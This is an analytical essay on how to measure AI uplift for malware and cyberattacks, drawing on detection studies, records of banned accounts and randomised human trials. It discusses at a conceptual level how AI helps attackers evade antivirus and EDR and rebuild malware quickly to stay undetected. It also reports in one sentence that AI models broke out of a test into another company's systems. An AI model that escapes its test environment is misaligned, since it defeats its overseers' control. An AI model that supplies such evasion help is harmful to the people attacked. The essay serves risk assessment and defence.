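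The attacker in the Sophos case broke in through a computer that Sophos was not monitoring. Sophos detected the malware when the attacker moved on to protected computers. If the attacker had stayed on the first computer, the case might never have entered Sophos' records, and the miss would not have lowered the company's recorded detection rate.

Palo Alto Networks and Arctic Wolf sell detection products, and each study supports its company's sales pitch. Palo Alto's Unit 42 concludes that existing products can stop AI-linked malware. Arctic Wolf emphasises the limits of signatures and promotes a product that does not rely on them. It reports that in a laboratory test this product blocked "the majority" of the samples before they ran, but gives no number. Outsiders can check only part of this work, because Unit 42 published the fingerprints of all 12 of its files but Arctic Wolf listed only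 seven of its 22,331.

### What a file with no detections might be

Arctic Wolf suggests that the 39% of files with no detections reflect "active evasion or novel construction". Some of those files may instead have been broken or harmless.

About half of all files submitted to VirusTotal have no detections, according to van Liebergen and colleagues, and most of those are probably harmless. Only 0.3% of new files had no detections at first and were later flagged by several engines. Arctic Wolf searched malware collections, so a larger share of its files were probably malicious. But some of its search rules could match harmless software. One looked for programs containing a password-like key to an AI service, which a badly written chatbot might also contain.

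Files that no antivirus engine flags can still be malicious. Van Liebergen and colleagues found about 190,000 undetected files that closely resembled groups of known malware, and judged them likely to be malicious.

Arctic Wolf also found programs that could not have done harm because they crashed immediately when they tried to load a component that does not exist, an error typical of AI-written code. It describes these as a small subset. However, it examined only 92 files by hand and chose them for variety and unusual features rather than at random, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of the whole collection worked.

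Arctic Wolf interprets the failures as evidence that novices were learning, because they could keep asking the AI for corrections until a program ran. That is plausible, but a broken file does not show whether its author ever succeeded. Researchers would have to run a random sample of the undetected files to find out what the 39% means.

### What 832 banned accounts asked for

AI companies can see requests for help that leave no trace in the finished malware. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified each account's activity using MITRE's ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

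Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to develop malware, making this one of the most common uses. Even more (84.4%) used AI for evasion, a broad category that includes disguising code and interfering with security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

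These percentages describe only the people Anthropic caught whose accounts had enough detail to analyse. If Anthropic's monitoring is especially good at noticing requests for malware and evasion, both will be overrepresented. The percentages also leave out people who used other companies' models or ran an open model on their own computers. Some other records are broader, such as the logs that Cisco's Talos security team collected from attackers' own computers, which ran AI coding tools from several companies. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses these logs.

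### Evasion as a sign of danger

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Evasion was about as common among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest-risk ones. A request for help with evasion is therefore almost useless for identifying dangerous accounts.

Suppose 83 of the 832 accounts, about 10%, were dangerous. If 84% of the dangerous accounts and 84% of the rest asked for help with evasion, that would be about 70 dangerous accounts and 629 others. The dangerous share of those that asked would be about 10%, the same as among all 832 accounts.

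Evasion can still be essential to an attack. Almost every attacker wants to avoid detection, so that goal doesn't distinguish a beginner from a spy. The study's categories also don't measure how well the evasion worked, so a novice who asks once for help disguising a script and a group that automatically rebuilds its malware both count as using AI for evasion.

Using AI for lateral movement was a much better marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But this use was too rare to be a good warning sign on its own, and it would miss anyone who had AI write the malware and then carried out the attack by hand.

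The number of methods a user sought help with is not a good measure either. The least skilled users averaged about 16, and the most skilled about 20. The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 methods, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group set up AI to link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little supervision.

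### Where the risk score may be circular

These findings depend on what goes into the score. Up to 35 points are for the threat the user poses, including intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for the model's ability to enable the harm and the user's type of access, and up to 30 are for actual or potential consequences.

Accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 10.5 points more on average than those that did not. An attacker moving through a victim's network has already broken in, so investigators will naturally give that account more points for consequences than one that only wrote malware. The consequences component alone could account for a gap of that size. Someone inside a victim's network is a serious concern, but the higher score may partly reflect that judgement rather than provide independent evidence for it.

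Any circularity would probably work against the finding on evasion. If "attempts to avoid detection" includes hiding malware from security software, accounts gained points for seeking help with evasion, yet evasion still did not distinguish the highest-scoring accounts. If the phrase refers only to hiding from Anthropic, it hardly affects the result.

Guru and colleagues checked for circularity by removing technical skill from the score. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the remaining points, and the accounts stayed in almost the same order, so skill was not driving the ranking. The same test with consequences removed would be more relevant to lateral movement.

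The score's rise over time has a similar problem. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher grew from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used 793 accounts from Anthropic, lists the number of "detection hits" among the signals behind the ratings, so better monitoring could raise an account's score even if its user behaved no differently. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the increase. They also point out that people requested more help with work inside networks and less with developing tools.

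Almost all of the accounts rated medium or higher were rated medium. Fewer than 1% of the accounts in Verizon's analysis, or seven at most, were rated high or critical. If "highest-risk" referred only to those two ratings, the comparison with low-risk accounts would rest on very few people.

Guru and colleagues state that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. They add the components together so that an account with working malware but no known victim still gets attention, which is sensible for deciding whom to investigate. To learn whether a particular kind of AI help makes attacks more dangerous, researchers would need to compare it with outcomes not used in the score, such as break-ins confirmed by victims.

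### From requests to successful attacks

Verizon also collects reports of real breaches, so it could roughly compare them with the misuse records. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods that Anthropic's banned users sought help with, but the share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. The number of successful phishing attacks could still have grown if other kinds of breach grew at a similar rate.

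Verizon also examined how unusual the requested methods were. MITRE already listed 55 malicious programs or hacking tools that used the median method, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a method with at most one known example. Most banned users were therefore asking for things that existing software could do, so AI gave less additional help to anyone who could find and use that software. A novice who couldn't find or use it might still have gained a great deal.

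## When do detection tests understate uplift, and when do they overstate it?

A novice who gains a great deal from AI and a novice who gains nothing can end up with programs that have the same detection rate, because an attacker needs more than an undetected file. A simple model separates the requirements:

success = f × u × g

Here f is the share of attempts that produce a working program, u is the share of working programs that stay undetected, and g is the share of those undetected programs that achieve the attacker's goal. Uplift is the change in f × u × g when someone gains access to AI. A detection test estimates only u, and often badly, so it can understate or overstate how much AI helps.

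*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does the same kind of calculation in more detail. It divides an attack into up to 14 steps and multiplies experts' estimates of how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. By the same logic, u must be measured by scanning only working programs, not a batch that includes broken ones. Each obstacle must also count only once. The paper sometimes sets the chance of evading defences at 100% because its estimates for other steps already include the risk of detection. Similarly, if a researcher calls a program "working" only when it runs on a protected computer, f already includes some evasion, and multiplying by u would count it twice.

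The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named. The examples hold g fixed and leave it out of the results, which doesn't change the ratios between them. A g of 0.2, for instance, would divide every result by five. But AI may also raise g by helping an attacker after the break-in, and a file scan wouldn't measure that either.

### A novice who buys concealment

Suppose a novice gets a working program from 5% of attempts without AI and from 50% with it. Detectors flag 90% of the programs the AI writes. But the novice pays a criminal service to disguise every program before using it, and 90% of the disguised programs stay undetected, whether or not AI wrote them. The share of attempts that produce a working, undetected program rises from 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45, a tenfold increase.

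A researcher who scans the AI's raw output would set u to 0.1 and estimate success at 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05. That looks like almost no uplift over the 0.045 the novice achieves without AI.

The mistake is to compare undisguised AI-written programs with disguised human-written ones. If detectors also flag 90% of the novice's own undisguised programs, a researcher who scanned both kinds would estimate success at 0.005 without AI and 0.05 with it. Both estimates are far too low, but the tenfold ratio is correct. So a poor measure of detection can still give the correct relative uplift if it is equally wrong for both groups and the researcher also measures f.

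A tenfold rise in f is much larger than the rise experts estimated for a more capable attacker. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about a criminal group attacking a large company. They told the experts to assume the group had a 25% chance of successfully developing and deploying its malware without AI. The experts raised that to 30 to 35% with the models of early 2025, and to 40 to 65% with a model that could solve every task in a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. These are rough guesses about models that are now old. Only seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the task.

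The criminal group also had less room to improve. Since no share can exceed 1, improving one factor can multiply success by at most 1 divided by that factor's current value. An attacker who starts at 25% can improve at most fourfold. The novice in the example could improve f up to 20-fold but u by only 11%, because bought concealment has already raised u to 0.9. A detection test would measure u, the factor where this novice has the least to gain.

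### Programs that escape detection because they are broken

Now suppose that 80% of an AI's programs escape detection but only 2% of them work. If the working programs escape as often as the broken ones, 1.6% of the programs both work and escape detection (0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016), about a third of the novice's success rate without AI. A report that "80% of AI-written malware evades antivirus software" would greatly overstate the AI's usefulness.

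Even 0.016 may be too high, because detectors may be less likely to flag a program that does nothing. In a batch of 1,000 programs, 980 are broken and 20 work. If 794 of the broken programs and six of the working ones escape detection, the evasion rate is still 80%, but success is only 0.006 because almost all the programs that escape are useless to an attacker.

A novice who noticed the problem could go back to working without AI, so the uplift would be about zero rather than negative. An attacker who didn't notice could lose time or release something useless. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated that AI lowered the expected harm from espionage, but the estimates came from a language model playing several experts. The rationale given was that AI tools would slow attackers down and sometimes mislead them. The paper attributes part of the drop to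 the simulated experts' overly narrow ranges, so this is weak evidence that AI makes anyone a worse attacker.

Real experiments also show that f varies much more than detection does. In Saha and Shukla's study, the best model produced more than twice as many runnable programs as the worst, but a typical antivirus engine missed 93 to 96% of each model's programs.

A good evasion result can be misleading because other weaknesses can limit a model's usefulness to attackers, even if evasion is its strongest skill. In an early Google DeepMind test, described in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) gave a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50 hacking exercises. Its highest success rate was 40%, in exercises on avoiding detection and hiding an attacker's identity. It succeeded in 30% of the malware development exercises and only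 about 6% of those on exploiting software flaws. The researchers concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Newer models are far better at exploiting flaws.

### One attempt or many

An AI that lowers a novice's success rate per attempt can still give a large advantage if it allows many more attempts. Suppose a novice can use the AI that succeeds in 1.6% of attempts to write 100 programs in a month. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one working, undetected program is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%. Without AI, the same novice succeeds in 4.5% of attempts but has time for only four, which gives a 17% chance.

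The novice must be able to find the one good program among the failures. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that this is often easy in cybersecurity, because an attack that works usually produces an obvious result, such as access to a protected account. When they had an open model try hacking exercises repeatedly, the chance that at least one run would succeed rose with more runs, though each extra run added less than the one before. With several kinds of improvement and only eight hours of computing on one advanced chip, an attacker could raise the model's score on one set of exercises by more than 40% of its starting value.

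Repetition helps most where an attacker can return to the same starting point. Someone can write and test a program on their own computer as often as they like. A live network retains the effects of earlier attempts: it may lock an account after several wrong passwords or block the attacker's address, and staff may start watching more closely. Repeated attempts can therefore make an attacker more likely to have a working, undetected program before the attack starts, even if they don't improve g. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* makes a related distinction between "efficacy uplift", a better chance of success per attack, and "volume uplift", more attacks. In its nine scenarios, the number of attacks per attacker was never the largest source of change. According to the simulated experts, fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would still limit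 how often criminals attacked.

The 80% chance also depends on the attempts being independent, but a model may repeat its mistakes. In the extreme case, a 2% success rate could mean that the AI always succeeds at one kind of program in 50 and always fails at the others. A novice who wanted a particular kind would then have about a 2% chance of getting it, however many times they tried. Because a 2% average could mean anything from a 2% to an 80% chance of success after 100 attempts, researchers need to repeat each task and report results for each one.

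Detectors also tend to miss the same programs. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) reports results for three antivirus engines on 14,679 malicious programs. One caught 95% and another 90%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would have missed 0.5% of the programs, but they missed 4%. A program that the weaker engine missed therefore had about a 40% chance of getting past the stronger one, which missed only 5% overall. Adding the third engine, which caught 88% alone, reduced the misses to 2%, compared with 0.06% if all three had been independent. Many engines already recognised the programs in the test, so the results may not carry over to new malware.

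Shared information probably explains some of this overlap. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* reports that Zhu and colleagues used a year of daily scans to identify five groups of engines whose verdicts tended to change at similar times. They concluded that antivirus companies widely copied one another's verdicts. Getting past one product therefore helps an attacker get past others.

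### Time spent undetected

AI can also help an attacker without changing the detection rate. Suppose each new version of a program lasts five days before detectors recognise it, and the attacker then starts on a replacement. Rebuilding takes ten days by hand or 0.1 days (2.4 hours) with AI. The attacker has an undetected program for 5 / (5 + 10) = 33% of the time without AI and 5 / (5 + 0.1) = 98% of the time with it. A test on the first day would show no difference, because both the hand-built and the AI-built versions would be undetected.

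In practice, some programs last longer than others. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that engines could recognise 41 to 47% of the files sent to VirusTotal as malware at first sight, because the files shared traits with earlier malware. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) notes that VirusTotal can take months or even years to flag some malicious files already in circulation. If half of each attacker's programs are detected immediately and half last ten days, the average is still five days and the long-run shares are still 33% and 98%, but a one-day test would now show a 50% detection rate for both attackers.

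The advantage is smaller for an attacker who plans ahead. Two programmers who each finish a new version every ten days, and who start five days apart, can supply one every five days and always have an undetected program available. For a well-funded team, AI would save two people's work without making the team harder to detect. A capable group could realistically run this kind of cycle, since Anthropic has described a Russian espionage operation that automated the rebuilding of its malware.

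Continuous access matters more in some attacks than in others. A thief who needs one afternoon to copy a customer database may not care that detectors will recognise the program next week, but that matters a great deal to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for the demanding stages of an attack. They propose tracking this with a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. For the demanding stages of each attack, evaluators would record how long the work takes with AI compared with people or older tools, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise it requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it against other targets. These records would clearly show a fall in working time from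 ten days to two hours.

### Would better defences remove the problem?

Behavioural detection may catch programs that static detection misses, so the novice's bought disguise could be less useful than the first example assumes. Suppose behavioural detection stops 80% of the programs that get past static detection. The share left undetected falls from 0.9 to 0.18, and the novice's chance of success becomes 0.009 without AI and 0.09 with it. Behavioural detection then prevents most of the harm and shrinks the absolute gain from AI from about 40 percentage points to 8, but AI still makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed.

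Detectors would cancel that advantage only if they let through AI-assisted programs a tenth as often as the novice's own. There is little evidence for such a difference, and AI-written programs were harder for Saha and Shukla's classifiers to recognise by their behaviour than ordinary malware. The benefit of behavioural detection also varies with the type of malware. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* describes a test of 160 variants written with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, against six antivirus products. Behavioural analysis was more likely to catch the ransomware, while "fileless" malware, which runs in memory without an ordinary program file, had the lowest detection rate.

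Defenders can also use AI to find malware sooner. *MalCVE* (2025) cites a test in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, recognised malware that antivirus software had not flagged. In a separate example, a language model correctly cleared a file that an antivirus company had flagged by mistake. Meta's researchers and their colleagues built a set of tests, *CyberSOCEval* (2025), because security teams had no reliable way to choose the best model for analysing malware and reports about attackers. AI can also speed up investigations. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, according to CSIS.

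When defenders recognise each new version of the malware sooner, every attacker is less successful, but the relative advantage of rebuilding quickly can grow. The table extends the invented example to this case.

| Days before detection | Time undetected, rebuilding by hand (10 days) | Time undetected, rebuilding with AI (0.1 days) | Advantage from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 98% | 3 times |
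| 1 | 9% | 91% | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 1% | 50% | 50 times |

In the last row, defenders have nearly stopped the attacker who works by hand and halved the time that the attacker who uses AI goes undetected. Potential victims are safer, but the attacker now depends on AI far more than before. A scan after one day would detect both attackers' programs, which might suggest that AI no longer helped. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* leaves defenders' responses out of its estimates, assuming that attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. If that assumption is wrong, its estimates of harm are probably too high.

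### Attackers who can't easily hide their malware

Buying a disguise for malware is cheap, but a novice still has to find a seller, pay in a way the police can't trace, and trust a criminal not to steal the money or the malware, and some won't manage it. Suppose only a quarter of novices buy a disguise, and 90% of their programs escape detection, compared with 10% of the other novices' undisguised programs. The average u is then 0.3. If AI improves only f, success rises from 0.015 to 0.15, which is still a tenfold increase.

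If AI also disguises programs as well as the sellers do, u rises to 0.9 for everyone and success reaches 0.45, a 30-fold increase. The high cost of concealment would then make AI more valuable, because AI would replace a service that many novices could not use. This fits the argument in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) that inexperienced attackers are more likely to adopt tools that need little expertise or money. A detection test could reveal the uplift from concealment if it compared the programs that novices actually release with and without AI, because the detection rate would fall from 70% to 10%.

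Detection may also be the main obstacle for skilled attackers. If a team's programs work 95% of the time but escape the target's defences only 20% of the time, perfecting the programs would raise the team's success rate only from 19% to 20%. Raising the escape rate to 60% would triple the success rate to 57%. For this team, a test of finished programs against the target's security software would measure the most important part of AI's help. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI companies, lists its members' danger thresholds as of January 2026. Anthropic's threshold includes "extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions" among its examples, so avoiding detection is part of the danger it describes, though the example refers to a whole intrusion rather than a single file.

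Researchers can easily misjudge which obstacle matters most by assuming that whatever is easy to test must be what limits attackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of phishing. Many studies showed that language models could write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing the emails was probably not what had limited the criminals, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt AI.

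### When a detection rate is informative

A detection rate is good evidence about uplift when the test meets these conditions:

- Detection is a serious obstacle for the type of attacker in question.
- Researchers confirm that each program does what the attacker wants, and report how many attempts failed.
- A comparison group does the same task without AI but with the other tools those people could really get, including bought concealment.
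- Detectors examine the version an attacker would release, after a realistic number of chances to test and revise it.
- The detectors resemble those on the target's computers, include behavioural detection, and have not already learned from the test files.
- Researchers repeat the test over time, and record how quickly defenders recognise a program and how quickly the attacker replaces it.

The first condition requires researchers to decide whose uplift they want to measure. CSIS recommends stating what the attacker already has, which obstacle the AI removes and which human or physical obstacles remain. It then recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends "bottleneck assessments", which test whether AI performs a difficult part of an attack significantly better than other available resources.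 One of its examples is developing complex malware.

Making sure the test files are new is hard. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) found that some new malware could be observed more than 100 days before it appeared in VirusTotal's collection. Antivirus companies may therefore have already written signatures for supposedly new test files or trained their classifiers on them. The paper proposes waiting for a set period and then testing on files that have only just appeared, but nobody may yet know which of those files are malicious. Researchers who have an AI write the programs avoid that problem, but the programs stop being new once a scanning service shares them with antivirus companies. For later scans, the researchers need both the original files, to measure how quickly defenders learn, and fresh ones, to measure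 how well detectors handle unfamiliar programs.

A large number of files can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a researcher makes 100 variants of each of four programs, and all the variants of a program usually pass or fail together, the test is closer to four observations than to 400. Adding more variants would make the result more precise for those four programs but reveal little about other programs.

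Researchers can still use a test that meets only some of the conditions to answer a narrower question. Scanning programs confirmed to be working malware shows whether particular defences detect them, even without a comparison group. Scanning AI-written and human-written programs side by side shows which are harder to detect. To estimate uplift, researchers also need to know how many working programs each group produced, how long the work took and whether the programs were good enough for a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence, because one test is unlikely to show conclusively whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

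BypassGym, the test of AI agents against EDR products, meets more of these conditions than the earlier studies of AI-written malware. But it has no comparison group, so its 79% success rate is not enough to calculate uplift. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that governments require AI developers to report the uplift their models may provide. A detection rate alone would not meet that requirement.

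## Can trials with human participants measure uplift better?

A randomised trial measures uplift directly because researchers assign access to the AI at random. With enough participants, the two groups start with about the same average skill, experience and motivation, so a later difference in results that is too large to be luck must come from access to the AI.

Comparisons without random assignment can be much larger but harder to interpret. NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking competition on the training platform Hack The Box, drew 120 active teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. But the AI teams may have been keener or better prepared to begin with.

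The effect on beginners is even less clear. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. Yet according to Help Net Security, lower-ranked teams gained the most from AI in the share of challenges they solved. These findings can both be true if the AI teams spent longer on problems that other teams gave up on. A team's rank depends partly on its use of AI, so a low rank does not necessarily mean inexperience. A trial avoids this problem by measuring participants' skill before they start.

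In an early study by Meta, everyone used the AI second, so any improvement could have come from practice. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, gave 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts, an hour to attack a practice system without AI. The same people then spent an hour on a similar challenge with Llama 3 405B, a Meta model that is now far out of date. Novices completed 22% more stages with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Assigning half the participants to use the AI first would have helped to separate its effect from that of practice.

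### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run a randomised trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues divided 157 people equally between a group with AI access and a control group without it. The participants ranged from novices to technically trained people, some with a background in cybersecurity. The AI group used chatbots based on leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

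The tasks were "capture the flag" exercises, in which participants retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove that their attack worked. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and they formed three complete attack chains. RAND's list of task areas doesn't include writing malware or avoiding detection, and nobody was defending the target systems. Participants may have written some attack code, but the results only measure how well they completed attacks and don't show whether security software would have stopped them.

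AI's effects on completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, so the gains on the easiest attack chain, 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, are uncertain. As an illustration with partly invented numbers, suppose the 157 people split evenly into two skill levels, and AI raised the novices' completion rate from 20% to 38%. With about 39 novices in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points, so a trial of this size could not rule out either no effect or a very large one.

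To have an 80% chance of detecting that 18-point gain, researchers would need nearly 100 novices in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 in each group. A statistically insignificant result from a trial this small is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help novices.

The two harder chains were even less informative, because nearly everyone failed them with or without AI. When a task is beyond both groups, completion rates can't show whether AI helped people get much further. Partial progress was more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which the AI teaches basic skills or encourages people to continue. In a malware trial, novices might similarly learn to set up their tools and write half a program. A detection test would miss that progress because they would have nothing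 to scan.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they compare only the people who finished. Random assignment makes the original groups similar, but it doesn't ensure that the finishers are. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make AI's effect on speed look smaller than it was.

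### Out of date before publication

By the time Aguirre and colleagues published the results on 28 May 2026, newer AI agents could already do everything the participants had failed to do. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. They gave it simple instructions that required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only when a process got stuck. The human participants had been given eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 in total.

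No novices took part in this follow-up, so it was not a trial. But almost nobody had completed the harder challenges without AI, so if novices could run the agent as easily as the researchers did, uplift on those challenges would be close to 100 percentage points. The real figure would be somewhat lower because, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge, some people would find installing the agent daunting.

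The trial used chatbots from August 2025, and the follow-up used agents available in April 2026. In those eight months, the harder challenges went from too difficult to reveal any uplift to too easy to tell strong models apart. AI has kept improving since. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network the UK institute had built.

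Trials in other fields also become outdated as models improve. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined a 2025 biology trial and found that its chatbots had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate.

RAND's follow-up also suggests that researchers can keep a trial useful at low cost by reusing the tasks and the control group's results when they test new models, since people without AI improve much more slowly than AI does. They need to reset the targets each time, because in the follow-up one model used progress that another model had made in an earlier attack.

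This method won't work indefinitely. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One warned that the same participants would perform differently six months later because people become more familiar with AI. Another distinguished how well people use a model today from how well they might use it after several years of practice. A trial measures only the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know both.

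### Skilled testers with an AI agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found much larger effects in a trial of penetration testing, in which people attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair access to AI. All but one participant in each group had at least an established record of hands-on testing, so the results provide little evidence about novices.

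Each participant had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same simulated network. The AI group used Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, the small model that also did best in BypassGym. The researchers ran the same AI once without a person. Participants reported findings, each of which was a distinct security weakness or result they had demonstrated. Experts checked every finding and gave it one to eight points for severity.

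| Result | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Had findings in the internal network | 13 people (65%) | 3 people (15%) | No |
| Attacked targets outside the permitted area | 15 people | 2 people | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had more findings and a higher score. The differences were large and consistent enough to be statistically significant despite the small sample. Even so, someone working without AI got the highest individual score.

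Access to the internal network is probably the most important result, because an attacker who never gets past the outer systems may be unable to reach the valuable data. The 50-point difference has a rough 95% confidence interval of 24 to 76 points, so the uplift is substantial but its size is uncertain.

The AI working alone had more findings than the average participant in either group but never reached the internal network. It kept working on an outer system that gave no way in. One participant whose AI stalled on the same system told it to try another, and then reached the internal network. A test of the AI alone would therefore have missed part of what a person could achieve with it. But the researchers ran the AI alone only once, and even an agent that usually succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing a single run.

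Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent needed almost no human help, but their agent used different models and had clearly defined goals. In the penetration test, someone had to decide which of many possible routes was worth pursuing. Human judgement may add more when a task is open-ended, and could add less as models improve.

Yu and colleagues also found that people using the same AI tended to attack in similar ways. Of the 13 who reached the internal network, 12 entered through the same system. If participants in a malware trial produced similar programs, a defender who learned to recognise one might catch many of the others.

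The participants' own reports did not reliably measure success. Experts rejected about a quarter of the 411 findings that the AI group reported and about a fifth of the 139 from the other group. Some reports written with AI overstated what the participant had achieved or named the wrong computer. A malware trial would need similar checks and would also have to measure detection, which Yu and colleagues did not.

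### Small groups and law-abiding volunteers

Skilled attackers are hard to recruit. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on a simulated network, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who worked for two eight-hour days. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees. Most of these studies were outside cybersecurity, and their median size was 110 participants. Trials of this size can detect a very large effect, like the one in the penetration test, but can easily miss a smaller one that would still matter if thousands of criminals used the same AI.

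The volunteers also aren't criminals. The penetration-testing trial paid participants about $150, whereas an extortionist might hope to make thousands of times as much and could keep trying for months. A criminal may also have accomplices, stolen passwords or favourite tools. These differences could make a trial overstate or understate uplift. For example, more time might reduce uplift by letting a criminal learn unaided what the AI would have explained, or increase it by letting the criminal get much better at using the AI.

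Experience with AI matters for the same reason. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Researchers can train all participants before a trial, or measure their experience and make sure both groups have a similar mix.

Control group participants with internet access can cheat by using a chatbot, which would make the groups more alike and hide some of the uplift. Researchers can supply laptops that block AI services, and some let participants admit to cheating without penalty after the trial. Participants will still know whether they've been given AI, so those in the AI group may persist longer because they expect to succeed. That would distort an estimate of the model's ability, but expectations may also affect how long real attackers persist.

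### When the AI refuses to help

Half of the AI group in RAND's trial had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people, or about one in five of the whole group, had to follow up three or more times for an answer. Requests for malware might be refused even more often than requests for help with hacking exercises.

Whether refusals are a flaw in the trial depends on what it is meant to measure. Researchers should leave a commercial product's safeguards in place if they want to learn how much help the public can get from it, but they need a version that rarely refuses if they want to learn how much the underlying model could help someone who got around those safeguards. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it could do authorised testing without frequent refusals. A malware trial could use three groups: one without AI, one with the product as sold, and one with the same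 model without its safeguards. The difference between the last two would show how much uplift the safeguards prevent.

How often a model refuses can also change during a trial. A researcher working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more often after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If such an update happens between one participant's session and another's, they don't use the same AI. To prevent this, researchers need the developer to keep one version available for the whole trial, or an open model that they run themselves.

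### Is a malware trial ethical?

A trial in which novices write malware could teach them harmful skills and leave behind code that someone could steal or release. The biology trial faced a similar problem, and its safeguards offer a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that an ethics board approved the plan and every later change. The researchers registered their design publicly before participants began. Experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the study, assessed the risks of publishing it and authorised publication.

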